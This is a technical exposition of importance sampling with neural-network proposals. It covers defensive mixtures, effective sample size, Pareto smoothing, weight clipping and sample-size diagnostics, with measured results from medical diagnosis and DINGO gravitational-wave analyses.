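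There is some evidence of good coverage in individual cases. For the gravitational-wave event GW151012, Dax and colleagues fitted a separate flow to a million samples from a standard sampler, then reweighted draws from that flow. This gave an estimated log Z of −16,412.89 ± 0.01, compared with −16,412.88 ± 0.01 from DINGO. They acknowledge that the test is not fully independent. The second flow also probably covers only the samples it was fitted to, so the test would have missed any mode that both DINGO and the standard sampler missed.

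Forward training makes good coverage likely for typical simulated observations, but it can't guarantee good coverage for a particular unusual observation, where a correction often matters most.

### Mixing in a broad distribution

One remedy for light tails is to take a fraction α of the draws from a broad distribution b(z), such as the prior. This is *defensive importance sampling*, which *Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) credits to Hesterberg (1995). The proposal becomes

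q_α(z) = (1 − α) q(z) + α b(z)

With α = 0.1, for example, a program draws from the network nine times out of ten on average and from b otherwise. It must compute every weight as g(z)/q_α(z), using the density of the full mixture, regardless of which component produced the draw. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), which uses the method in particle physics, specifies this rule.

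When b is the prior, q_α is never less than α times the prior. Since g is the prior times the likelihood,

w(z) = g(z)/q_α(z) ≤ prior × likelihood / (α × prior) = likelihood/α

*Bayesian comparison of Langevin dynamics for cell motility from positional observation* (2026) adds the prior to its proposal, a mixture of bell curves centred on the peaks of the posterior. This makes the proposal positive wherever the prior is, and the result less sensitive to regions the bell curves missed. As long as the likelihood has a maximum, the weights do too, so their variance is finite.

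Mixing in the prior does little harm, because q_α is also at least (1 − α) times q. With α = 0.1, no weight can increase by more than about 11%. The benefit can be large. For example, the bell-curve proposal with variance 0.5 has weights with infinite variance. Mixing in 10% of a prior with variance 100 reduces the average squared weight to about 1.35 and limits the largest weight to about 4.5 times the average.

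The best α depends on the network's accuracy. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound on the variance with two terms. The first is proportional to a measure of the network's error divided by α, and the second is α/(1 − α), so a more accurate network needs a smaller share of broad draws. The bound also requires b to have heavy enough tails. For bell curves, b's variance must be larger than the target's. A prior will usually meet this requirement because observations tend to narrow the range of plausible explanations.

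However, a limit on the weights doesn't help with a missed mode unless some of the broad draws land there. Suppose the network in the two-peak example covers only the right-hand peak and b is again a prior with variance 100. About 15% of the prior's draws fall within two units of the missing peak, so with α = 0.1, about 1.5% of all draws land there and the correction works. With ten unknowns, each with the same 15% chance, only about one draw in two billion would land near the missing peak.

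The mixture can also do worse than the broad distribution alone. *Importance sampling squared* used an equal mixture of a fitted bell curve and the broad distribution for one of its models. For another, the mixture gave strongly skewed estimates of the log-likelihood, so the paper used only the broad distribution.

The same idea can stabilize training. *An efficient likelihood-free Bayesian inference method based on sequential neural posterior estimation* (2023) trains a network in rounds, drawing new explanations in each round from the network's latest estimate of the posterior. Because these explanations come from a proposal instead of the prior, the method weights each training example by the prior divided by the proposal. An example from a region where the proposal is very small could dominate the loss, so the method mixes a broad distribution, such as a uniform one, into the proposal.

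### Forward training for a single observation

The forward divergence can also be estimated from scores, without simulated observations. For one fixed observation,

KL(p||q) = constant − (1/Z) × average of [likelihood(z) × log q(z)] over draws from the prior

Z is constant, so it doesn't affect which q is best. Baruah (2025) tested this method in *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* by drawing explanations from the prior, weighting each by its likelihood, and fitting a flow to the weighted sample.

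In simple tests with two or three separate peaks, flows that started from a single bell curve covered all the peaks but left thin bridges of probability between them. The forward loss barely penalizes these bridges, so flows with and without them had nearly identical losses. Samples from the bridges get weights close to zero in reweighting, so they are mostly wasted. Most of the bridges disappeared when the flow started from a mixture with one bell curve per peak. With three peaks, starting from two bell curves gave worse results on some measures of accuracy than starting from one.

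Baruah also tried the method on a particle-physics problem with four unknowns, based on the decay of B mesons. The measurements fit two separate solutions. The problem splits into two parts small enough for accurate numerical integration, so the exact answer is available for comparison.

| Method | Share of the larger mode | log Z |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8111 | −9.4989 |
| Flows starting from one bell curve | 0.824 ± 0.001 | |
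| Flows starting from two bell curves | 0.819 ± 0.006 | |
| One flow after reweighting | 0.8100 ± 0.0011 | −9.5032 ± 0.0019 |

The uncertainties for the uncorrected flows are the spread among five networks. The networks that started from one bell curve agreed closely, but their shared error of 0.013 was more than ten times their spread. All five had learned from the same weighted sample, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were accurate.

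For the correction, Baruah took 200,000 draws from a mixture of 90% flow and 10% prior, and 192,581 of them fell within the prior's limits. The effective sample size of those draws, roughly the equivalent number of equally weighted draws, was 118,672, or 62% of the 192,581. Reweighting removed the error in the mode's share. The estimate of Z was 0.4% too low, an error about twice the stated uncertainty, so Baruah treats that uncertainty as approximate.

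Finding the posterior took the most computation. Training required about 45 million draws from the prior to obtain a sample worth about 9,500 equally weighted draws, or some 4,700 likelihood evaluations per effective draw. Baruah also clipped the largest training weights. Once trained, the flow needed only about 1.6 evaluations per effective draw. Ten further rounds of training on samples from the mixture didn't improve it.

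This method still relies on draws from the prior to find every mode. If a mode occupied one part in 100 million of the prior, there would be about a 64% chance that all 45 million draws missed it. Despite the paper's title, Baruah says the method is not amortized in the usual sense, because each new set of measurements requires new likelihood evaluations and new training.

### Proposals aimed at one question

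So far the aim has been to make q resemble p. For a single known question, that isn't the best proposal. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, show that self-normalized estimates have a limit on their accuracy that no proposal can overcome. With a large number of draws n, the mean squared error is approximately

(1/n) Σ q(z) [p(z)/q(z)]² [f(z) − P(A)]²

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so this is at least

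(1/n) [Σ p(z) |f(z) − P(A)|]²

For a proposition A with probability P, the sum in the second formula is 2P(1 − P), so the typical error is at least 2P(1 − P)/√n. The proposal that achieves this minimum puts half its probability on explanations under which A holds and half on the others.

In the four-explanation example, the floor is 0.365/√n. The flawed network happened to divide its draws evenly and came very close, at 0.366/√n. A perfect network, which samples from the exact posterior, would have done slightly worse on this question, at 0.427/√n.

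The difference is large for rare events. If A has a probability of one in a million, n draws from the exact posterior give a relative error of about 1,000/√n, because A holds in almost none of them. The best self-normalized estimate has a relative error of about 2/√n. This kind of problem would arise for a guardrail that estimates the probability of a rare harm.

Goliński and colleagues get below the floor by using separate proposals for the two parts of the fraction:

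P(A) = Σ g(z) f(z) / Σ g(z)

A single proposal can't be ideal for both sums unless f is constant. The ideal proposal is proportional to g(z)f(z) for the top sum and to g(z) for the bottom sum. In the four-explanation example, the ideal top proposal would draw explanation 1 with probability 0.30/0.38 and explanation 3 with probability 0.08/0.38. Dividing g by these probabilities gives 0.38 for either draw. Every draw from the ideal bottom proposal gives 0.50, so one draw from each proposal is enough to get exactly 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. If f can be negative, a third proposal handles its negative part.

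Real networks only approximate these ideal proposals, but the error can now approach zero as they improve. The bottom network uses ordinary forward training. The top network also trains on simulated pairs, but the loss for each pair is multiplied by f(z), so only explanations relevant to the question count. If f is rarely above zero, the developer can draw more of the relevant explanations and weight them to correct for the oversampling. One network can also learn a family of questions by taking a description of the question as an extra input.

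Goliński and colleagues tested their method, *amortized Monte Carlo integration*, on tail probabilities of bell curves. In one dimension, the ordinary proposal trained to match the posterior usually produced no draws in the tail, even with large samples, so it estimated the probability as zero. A self-normalized estimate that drew equally from the two specialized networks came close to the theoretical minimum error for that kind of estimate. Separate estimates had errors below that minimum. In five dimensions, where the networks were less accurate, the separate estimates still beat both alternatives, but their errors were no longer below the minimum.

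Another experiment simulated cancer patients with two noisy tumour measurements taken five days apart. The task was to predict the expected loss from a treatment, where the loss depended on the tumour's size after 100 days. The ordinary approach needed about 10,000 samples to match the accuracy of the separate proposals with two samples from each. The loss function was invented for illustration, so the experiment shows how much computation separate proposals could save but did not test whether they are clinically useful.

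Separate proposals don't always help. A self-normalized estimate uses the same draws for both sums, so their errors largely cancel when the same explanations matter for both. Independent draws lose this advantage. Rainforth and colleagues also calculate that separate proposals can require two to three times as much computation for the same number of draws per estimate, although they show how to reduce the waste by reusing draws. The answer can also exceed 1, because the two estimates no longer share their weights. And if the top network misses some of the explanations under which A holds, its draws will usually lead to an underestimate of A's probability, however accurate the bottom network is.

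## Judging the correction from the spread of the weights

If a network matched the posterior exactly, every draw would have the same weight, equal to Z. The further the network is from the posterior, the more the weights vary, so their spread gives some idea of how well the correction has worked. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*, or ESS:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Dividing it by n gives the *sample efficiency*, e. Multiplying g by a constant changes neither number, so both can be computed without Z.

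The ten draws in the four-explanation example had weights of 0.75 (four times), 0.25 (four times), 0.8 and 0.2. The weights add up to 5.0 and their squares to 3.18, so the effective sample size is 25/3.18, or about 7.9, and the efficiency is about 0.79.

### Where the formula comes from

The effective sample size depends only on n and the coefficient of variation of the weights, CV, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average squared weight equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

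ESS = n × (mean of w)² / (mean of w²) = n / (1 + CV²)

In the example, CV is 0.26/0.50 = 0.52, which again gives 10/1.27, or 7.9.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, start from the intended meaning of "effective sample size", which is the number of draws from the exact posterior that would give an answer with the same variance as the weighted one. They trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and estimate that thousands of publications use it, but they could not find a published article with the complete derivation.

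A shorter derivation starts from the previous section's formula for the long-run error of a self-normalized estimate, which can be rewritten as

(1/n) Σ p(z) × [p(z)/q(z)] × [f(z) − P(A)]²

Draws from the exact posterior would give the same expression without the ratio p/q. The sum is a posterior average of the product of two quantities, the ratio p/q and the squared deviation of f from its mean. If these were uncorrelated, the average of the product would be the product of the averages. The variance would then be larger than with exact draws by a factor of

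Σ p(z)²/q(z) = 1 + χ²(p||q)

where χ²(p||q) is the *chi-squared divergence* of p from q, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree. On this assumption, n weighted draws are worth n/(1 + χ²) exact ones. The formula for ESS estimates this number from the sample. As n grows, the mean weight approaches Z and the mean squared weight approaches Z²(1 + χ²), so the sample efficiency approaches 1/(1 + χ²).

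In the bell-curve examples of the previous section, the average squared weight was 1 + χ². A proposal with 2.5 times the target's variance therefore has a limiting efficiency of 0.80, and one with ten times the variance still has 0.44. Putting the proposal in the wrong place lowers the efficiency more. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a general formula for bell curves, which reduces to 1 + χ² = exp(m²) when the target and proposal have the same width and the proposal is off by m standard deviations.

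| Proposal off by | 1 + χ² | Limiting efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.00012 |

A large effective sample size is desirable because it limits the error of the estimates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review a bound on the worst-case error of self-normalized estimates. For probabilities, it implies that the mean squared error is at most (1 + χ²)/n for any proposition. If n/(1 + χ²) is 10,000, the typical error is therefore at most 0.01. The bound depends on the true χ², but in practice only the estimate from the weights is available.

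With few draws, that estimate is a poor measure of a particular sample's accuracy. Ten draws with counts of 5, 3, 2 and 0 gave a corrected answer of 0.88 instead of 0.76, yet their effective sample size was 8.7, higher than the 7.9 of the sample that gave exactly the right answer.

### The error of the estimated evidence

The spread of the weights relates most directly to the error in Ẑ, because Ẑ is simply their average. Its relative error is CV/√n, and the definition of efficiency gives CV² = (1 − e)/e. For small errors, the relative error of Ẑ is also the absolute error of its logarithm. Dax and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of log Ẑ as

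√[(1 − e) / (n e)]

With an efficiency of 0.10 and 100,000 draws, this error is about 0.0095. The bias of log Ẑ described earlier is only about 0.00005. Halving the efficiency to 0.05 raises the error to 0.014, and it would take about 211,000 draws to bring it back to 0.0095.

The formula breaks down when the efficiency is very low. The stated error never exceeds 1 nat, however bad the network is, because the effective sample size, n × e, is never below 1. Suppose the posterior is a bell curve with variance 1 and the network outputs the same curve shifted by ten standard deviations. With 1,000 draws, log Ẑ will typically be about 25 nats too low, but the formula will still give an error of just under 1. An error bar close to 1 therefore means that the estimate of Z is probably worthless.

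### What the effective sample size leaves out

The derivation assumed that the ratio p/q is uncorrelated with the squared deviation of f. This removed f from the formula, so the effective sample size is the same for every question. But the number of draws from p that would actually match the accuracy of the weighted draws can differ a lot between questions. The table below gives this number for every ten weighted draws in the four-explanation example, calculated for the long run from the full variance formula.

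| Proposition | True probability | Exact draws that ten weighted draws are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 3 | 0.16 | 6.5 |
| Explanation 1 or 2 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| Explanation 1 or 3 (proposition A) | 0.76 | 13.7 |
| Explanation 4 | 0.04 | 22.9 |

The formula gives 7.9 for all of them. The network draws explanation 4 two and a half times as often as the posterior would, which helps with questions about explanation 4. It draws explanation 3 too rarely, which makes questions about explanation 3 harder to answer. If a network rarely sampled a harm, the effective sample size would likewise overstate how much the draws reveal about that harm.

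Kong and two co-authors thought it "nice" that the formula doesn't involve f, and this is convenient, because the same number can be reported with every answer. Elvira and colleagues see the absence of f as evidence that the approximation must be loose. They also object to the number's limits. It can't exceed n, although well-chosen draws can be worth more than exact ones, as the last two rows of the table show. It also can't fall below 1, although draws with infinite variance are worth nothing by the original definition. They regard this failure to detect infinite variance as a major defect.

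The bell-curve examples show that effective sample size can favor the more dangerous proposal. A proposal with half the target's variance has infinite χ², so its efficiency falls to zero as the number of draws grows, but extremely slowly. A rough calculation puts its typical efficiency at about 0.7 with 1,000 draws and about 0.5 with a million. The proposal with ten times the target's variance is safer because its weights have an upper limit, yet its efficiency is only 0.44.

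Finally, the formula depends only on the weights, not on where the draws are. Some algorithms resample: they copy draws in proportion to their weights and give all the copies equal weight. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula then gives an effective sample size of n, even if all n copies are of the same draw.

### Fitting a curve to the largest weights

The danger of infinite variance comes from the largest weights, so they are worth examining separately. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve to them and use it to judge the weights and make them less erratic. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes the procedure, which works as follows for n draws.

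1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. For 10,000 draws, M is 300.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. Above a threshold μ, its density at y is (1/σ)[1 + k(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/k − 1), where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail.
3. Replace the M weights, in order of size, with evenly spaced values from the fitted distribution.
4. Reduce any weight that now exceeds the largest original weight to that value, and leave the others alone.

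The smoothed weights then replace the raw weights in the self-normalized estimate, which makes the estimate less sensitive to the exact size of the largest weight. Vehtari and colleagues report a smaller mean squared error with smoothed weights than with raw weights or weights cut off at a limit.

When the fitted shape k is positive, the probability that a weight exceeds a large value x shrinks in proportion to x^(−1/k). The variance of the weights is finite only if k is below 0.5, and their mean is finite only if k is below 1. For a bell-curve proposal narrower than its target, with s² times the target's variance, k is 1 − s² far out in the tail. The proposal with half the target's variance therefore has k = 0.5, the point at which the variance of the weights becomes infinite. The broad proposal has a negative k because its weights have an upper limit. So k ranks the two proposals correctly,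 whereas the effective sample size ranked them in the wrong order.

For years, the usual advice was to trust estimates with k below 0.5, accept those between 0.5 and 0.7, and distrust anything higher. Current versions of loo, an R package that implements the method, require k to be below the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), where n is the number of draws. The limit is 0.67 with 1,000 draws and 0.7 with about 2,200 or more.

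A rough calculation shows why such a limit makes sense. The largest of n weights grows in proportion to n^k, while their sum grows in proportion to n as long as their mean is finite. The largest weight's share of the sum is therefore roughly n^(k − 1). Keeping this share below a tenth requires k below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), or equivalently n above 10^(1/(1 − k)).

| k | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
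| 0.6 | 320 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion |

The variance is infinite at k = 0.6, but a few thousand draws can still give a usable answer. Beyond 0.7, the number of draws needed soon becomes impractical, and a small error in the estimate of k changes that number enormously.

The estimate of k still depends on which explanations the network happened to draw. If the tail is smooth, the fitted curve can predict weights somewhat larger than any in the sample, but it cannot detect a separate group of explanations with huge weights if none of them has been drawn.

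Smoothing has also spread to related methods. *Pathfinder* (2021) fits several quick approximations to a posterior and uses smoothed weights to choose which of their draws to keep. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) examines smoothing when the weighting takes place in stages.

### Clipping the weights

A cruder remedy is *clipping*, or truncation, which replaces every weight above some limit c with c. This lowers the variance by preventing any single draw from dominating the estimate. *Pathfinder* credits Ionides (2008) with showing that truncation makes the estimate more efficient, and describes Pareto smoothing as a continuous generalization of it.

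The cap introduces bias because it removes part of the correction where the most correction is needed. The ten draws from the four-explanation example show the effect of lowering the cap.

| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Corrected probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 8.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 9.96 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.50 |

With a cap of 0.20, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum and the answer is the network's uncorrected 0.50. Because the network is the same in every row, the improvement in the effective sample size comes entirely from discarding the correction.

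*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in practice. Picchini works with models that can simulate data but whose likelihood can't be computed. He uses a mixture of bell curves as the proposal and trains a classifier to estimate the likelihood up to a constant. He then draws 10,000 explanations and lowers any weight above the 100th largest to that value.

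One test used an epidemic model with two unknowns, the infection rate and the recovery rate, and ten sets of simulated observations. The effective sample sizes ranged from 1.2 to 194.4 before clipping and from 899.9 to 1,719.9 after clipping. Four of the ten data sets are shown here.

| Data set | ESS before clipping | ESS after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1,374.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 1,700.1 |
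| 7 | 194.4 | 1,454.9 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 899.9 |

Data set 7 had by far the best weights of these four, but data set 4 had a higher effective sample size after clipping. The clipping rule also guarantees any network, however poor, an effective sample size of at least 100 out of 10,000 draws. This is because clipping leaves at least 100 draws tied for the largest weight, and the effective sample size can't be smaller than the number of tied draws.

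Picchini compared the clipped answers with reference posteriors and found them very satisfactory for every data set except number 10. The uncorrected proposals tended to be too narrow, and the clipped correction widened them. With an effective sample size of 1.2, the unclipped answer would have depended almost entirely on one draw, so some bias from clipping was well worth accepting. But the evidence for the clipped answers comes from the comparison with reference posteriors. A user with a new problem wouldn't have those, and couldn't judge the answers from the clipped effective sample size instead.

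The proposal may not be the only cause of the low effective sample sizes before clipping. Picchini notes that the weights can also become unstable when the classifier's estimate of the likelihood is noisy. He cites results showing that clipped estimates still converge as the number of draws grows, if the number of clipped weights grows slowly enough. But they converge to the posterior implied by the classifier, so any error in the classifier remains. Anyone who clips weights should also report the effective sample size before clipping.

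### Why a small estimated variance proves little

Another common check is to keep drawing until the estimated variance of the answer falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this is unsound. They consider the version with Z known, which averages f × p/q over the draws, and the usual estimate of its variance:

v = (1/n²) Σ f(zᵢ)² [p(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ)]² − (estimate)²/n

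Their theorem is that, for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, no larger than ε^(−2) × 2^(1 + ε^(−3)), at which v is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every proposal, every posterior and every f whose average square under the posterior is at most 1, which includes all probabilities. But the number of draws needed for an accurate answer depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. For a hard enough problem, the check will therefore probably be passed long before the answer is accurate.

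For a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10^303 draws, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether a more reasonable one exists. The theorem establishes the flaw in principle, and they use an example to show that it matters at realistic sample sizes.

In the example, the proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The function f is 1 everywhere, so the right answer is 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran up to a million draws. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

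A typical draw has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016. A draw with 70 heads has a weight of about 3,700, but the fair coin produces 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 draws. Suppose someone takes 1,000 draws, the highest has 65 heads, and the other counts are about as expected. The estimate is then about 0.16 with a standard error of 0.06, so the true answer is 14 standard errors away. The standard error is too small because the sample is missing the same rare, heavily weighted draws that would correct the estimate.

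People mostly use self-normalized checks instead, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they have no proof that these fail in the same way. The later results of Sanz-Alonso and Wang cover self-normalized estimates, but they concern how many draws are needed for accuracy, and don't establish whether the weights would show that there were too few draws.

The effective sample size does somewhat better in the coin example. It is only about 7 for those 1,000 draws, which is a clear warning. The theorem can't carry over directly to the effective sample size. If the proposal and the target are bell curves of equal width, moving them further apart puts nearly all the weight on one draw in a sample of any fixed size. The effective sample size then stays close to 1, as it should.

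The estimated standard error of a self-normalized answer is less trustworthy. If Wᵢ is the share of the total weight belonging to draw i, the usual formula is

standard error = √[Σ Wᵢ² (f(zᵢ) − P̂(A))²]

Suppose one draw has a weight of 1,000, the other 999 have weights of 0.01, and A holds only under the heavy one. The estimated probability of A is 0.99, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.01. The standard error is small even though the answer depends on a single draw, because that draw also determines P̂(A) and so deviates little from it. The effective sample size is 1.02, so anyone who looked at it alongside the standard error would notice the problem.

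### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that a check is unlikely to work if it depends on the accuracy of another importance sampling estimate. They suggest looking at the largest weight's share of the total instead:

Q = max(wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Their criterion is that the expected value of Q over repeated samples of size n should be below a threshold such as 0.01. Q always lies between 0 and 1, so averaging it over repeated samples gives a stable estimate, and the unknown Z cancels. The disadvantage is the computation needed to draw and score all those samples.

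The idea is that when n is too small, the few largest weights make up much of the sum. In the sample of 1,000 coin draws above, the draw with 65 heads has about a third of the total weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis estimated the expected share from 500 repetitions at each sample size, and these estimates correctly showed that the small samples were inadequate. They also tried the expected share on a problem from Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves. It was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws, began to get small around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

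For a single sample, this check overlaps heavily with the effective sample size (ESS). The sum of the squared shares is at least Q², so the largest share, Q, is at most 1/√ESS. An ESS of 10,000 therefore guarantees that no draw has more than 1% of the weight. The largest share is most informative for smaller samples, where it shows whether one draw dominates.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small expected share is necessary for an accurate estimate. Their proof that it is also sufficient requires extra conditions, and they give a counterexample to sufficiency in general. Suppose the network draws each of N explanations with equal probability. One explanation has slightly more than half the posterior probability, and the others share the rest equally. The ratio p/q is then (N + 1)/2 for the special explanation and 1/2 for every other.

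With a million explanations and 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that the special one never comes up. The estimate of Z is then half the true value, and the corrected answer gives the special explanation zero probability, although it is more likely than all the others combined. The spread of the weights doesn't reveal the error. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, and the estimated error of log Z is zero. The largest share is 0.001, and even its expected value over repeated samples is only about 0.002, well below the threshold. The weights have no tail to fit a Pareto curve to.

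## Measured results in medical diagnosis and gravitational-wave astronomy

In real applications nobody knows the exact answer, so researchers test reweighting against slower methods that have errors of their own. Two networks have enough published results to show how well reweighting performs: a 2017 network for medical diagnosis and DINGO, the gravitational-wave network mentioned earlier.

### The Universal Marginalizer

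A diagnostic model must handle whatever findings a patient reports. If each of 100 yes-or-no variables can be present, absent or unknown, there are about 5 × 10^47 possible sets of findings. Douglas and colleagues, most of whom worked at the London health company Babylon, trained a single network, the *Universal Marginalizer*, to accept any such set and output a probability for every variable in the model.

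1. Draw a complete case from the model, going from causes to effects, so that every variable has a value.
2. Pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, and hide each variable with that probability.
3. Show the network the values that remain, and have it output a probability for every variable.
4. Adjust the network to give higher probability to the values in the complete case.

This is forward training on simulated pairs, applied to each variable separately. Because the hiding probability varies from case to case, the network trains on cases with few findings as often as cases with many.

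Douglas and colleagues compared four network sizes. Their reference answers were also estimates, computed from 300 million samples of the model. The table gives the results for networks that received the prior probability of each hidden variable as an input, though adding this input made little difference. The last column shows the largest error among all the variables for each set of findings, averaged over the sets.

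| Hidden layers | Mean error | Average worst error |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 2,048 units | 0.0060 | 0.32 |
| One layer of 4,096 units | 0.0052 | 0.30 |
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 0.0083 | 0.47 |
| Two layers of 2,048 units | 0.0071 | 0.43 |

The best network was wrong by half a percentage point on average. But its largest error on each set of findings averaged about 30 percentage points, which could matter a lot if the error was in the probability of a serious disease. The two-layer networks did worse, but they may have needed more training than the 20,000 iterations that all four networks received.

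To correct these errors, Douglas and colleagues used the network as a proposal for importance sampling. They measured results only for the faster compromise mentioned earlier, a hybrid scheme that draws each variable, causes first, from the mixture

β × (network's probability) + (1 − β) × (model's probability given the sampled causes)

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary importance sampling from the model, which ignores any findings further down the chain of causes, and β = 1 gives the independent sampling that did badly in the earlier example of two linked conditions. Suppose the first condition in that example also has a prior probability of 0.001. With β = 0.25, once the first condition is present, the second is drawn with a probability of about 0.75, so the pair turns up about once in 1,300 draws instead of once in a million.

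The measure of success was the correlation between the estimated and reference probabilities.

| Proposal | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model only (β = 0) | 2,000,000 | 92% |
| Hybrid (β = 0.25) | 250,000 | above 95% |
| Hybrid (β = 0.25) | 2,000,000 | 96% |

The hybrid did better with an eighth of the samples, and any β between 0.1 and 0.5 gave the same advantage. This is probably partly because the mixture works like defensive importance sampling. With β = 0.25, no single variable can multiply the weight by more than 1.33. But this protection weakens as variables are added, because 100 such factors could multiply to about 3 × 10^12.

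The result shows that the network makes importance sampling faster. It is weaker evidence that the corrected probabilities are accurate, because estimates that were all exactly half the true values would still have a correlation of 100%. The tests also compare the answers with the model, not with the illnesses of real patients.

### Correcting DINGO on black hole mergers

The evidence from astronomy is more detailed. When two black holes spiral together and merge, they send out gravitational waves, and the shape of the signal depends on 15 unknowns: the two masses, six numbers for the spins, the distance, two coordinates on the sky, the tilt and polarization of the system, and the time and phase of the merger. To score one set of values, a program simulates the wave they would produce, subtracts it from the data, and computes how probable the remainder would be as detector noise.

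Dax and colleagues call DINGO with importance sampling DINGO-IS. They tested it with two models of the waves, IMRPhenomXPHM, which is fairly fast to compute, and SEOBNRv4PHM, which is much slower. For each event they took 100,000 draws, using one GPU and 64 CPU cores. The numbers here come from the version of their paper published in 2023.

| Method | Time per event |
|---|---|
| DINGO without correction | about 20 seconds |
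| DINGO-IS, faster wave model | usually under 1 hour |
| DINGO-IS, slower wave model | about 10 hours |
| Standard nested sampling, faster wave model | about a week |
| Standard samplers, slower wave model | several months |

The correction can therefore take over 100 times as long as the network's own answer. Simulating the waves accounts for most of this time. Because the draws are independent, running them on more processors would save time, unlike with a long random walk.

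Dax and colleagues first checked two real events, GW150914 (the first gravitational-wave signal detected) and GW151012. They compared their distribution for each unknown with the one from LALInference, an established MCMC program. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds 0.69 nats. They adopt the convention that two results are indistinguishable if no unknown has a divergence above 0.002 nats. The table gives the divergences in thousandths of a nat, so the limit is 2.

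| Event | Method | Mean divergence | Largest divergence | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | DINGO | 2.2 | 7.2 | |
| GW150914 | DINGO-IS | 0.5 | 1.4 | −15,831.87 ± 0.01 |
| GW150914 | Bilby | 1.8 | 4.0 | −15,831.78 ± 0.10 |
| GW151012 | DINGO | 9.0 | 53.4 | |
| GW151012 | DINGO-IS | 0.7 | 2.2 | −16,412.88 ± 0.01 |
| GW151012 | Bilby | 1.1 | 4.1 | −16,412.73 ± 0.09 |

Reweighting removed most of the error. Before correction, the error was largest for GW151012's chirp mass, a combination of the two masses that controls how quickly the wave's frequency rises. After correction, the largest divergence for that event was just over the limit. Bilby, a standard package used here with nested sampling, was over the limit for both events, so the results of the two conventional programs differed more from each other than the DINGO-IS results differed from the MCMC results. The sample efficiencies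 were 28.8% for GW150914 and 12.5% for GW151012.

### Checking the evidence for bias

Nested sampling starts with points spread over the prior and repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring point with a higher-scoring one. It estimates Z from how fast the remaining region shrinks. The stated error on log Z was about ten times smaller for DINGO-IS, but a small error bar doesn't show that the value is right. Bilby's estimates were higher for both events, by 0.09 and 0.15, or 0.9 and 1.7 times Bilby's stated error. This could be chance, or the network could have missed part of the posterior, which would make the DINGO-IS estimate too low.

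Dax and colleagues applied the test mentioned earlier to GW151012, replacing DINGO with a flow fitted to samples from Bilby, a standard sampler. The samples came from 50 Bilby runs, each of which took about a day on ten processor cores. Reweighting draws from the flow had an efficiency of 8.3% and gave almost the same log Z as DINGO-IS. This value was 0.16 lower than Bilby's own estimate. If Bilby had found a large region that DINGO missed, the reweighted draws should have given a higher log Z than DINGO-IS, but they didn't.

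The paper says the test is not fully independent but doesn't explain why. Besides the risk that both programs missed the same region, the two estimates use the same likelihood, the same method of adding the phase, and the same general type of network, so a mistake in any of these could affect both. The test is still good evidence against one particular kind of missing mass, but it is so demanding that Dax and colleagues don't expect anyone to run it routinely.

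### Results for 42 events

Dax and colleagues then analyzed all 42 events in two catalogues that fell within the range of masses used in training.

| Wave model | Median efficiency | Range | Events below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMRPhenomXPHM | 10.9% | below 0.05% to 32.6% | 4 |
| SEOBNRv4PHM | 4.4% | 0.1% to 31.0% | 8 |

At the two median efficiencies, 100,000 draws are equivalent to about 10,900 and 4,400 equally weighted draws, enough for most purposes. According to the paper, typical efficiencies are about 100 times those of standard samplers. An easier version of the problem, with a simpler wave model and a narrower range of masses, gave a median efficiency of 36.8% over 37 events.

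The lowest efficiencies mostly have plausible explanations. GW200322 had an efficiency near zero under both wave models. Its chirp mass is close to the lower edge of the training range, and the event may be only a random fluctuation in the noise. GW200129 reached 0.1% under one model and 0.4% under the other. A burst of detector noise overlapped with that signal, and the orbit may have wobbled too strongly for either model to describe.

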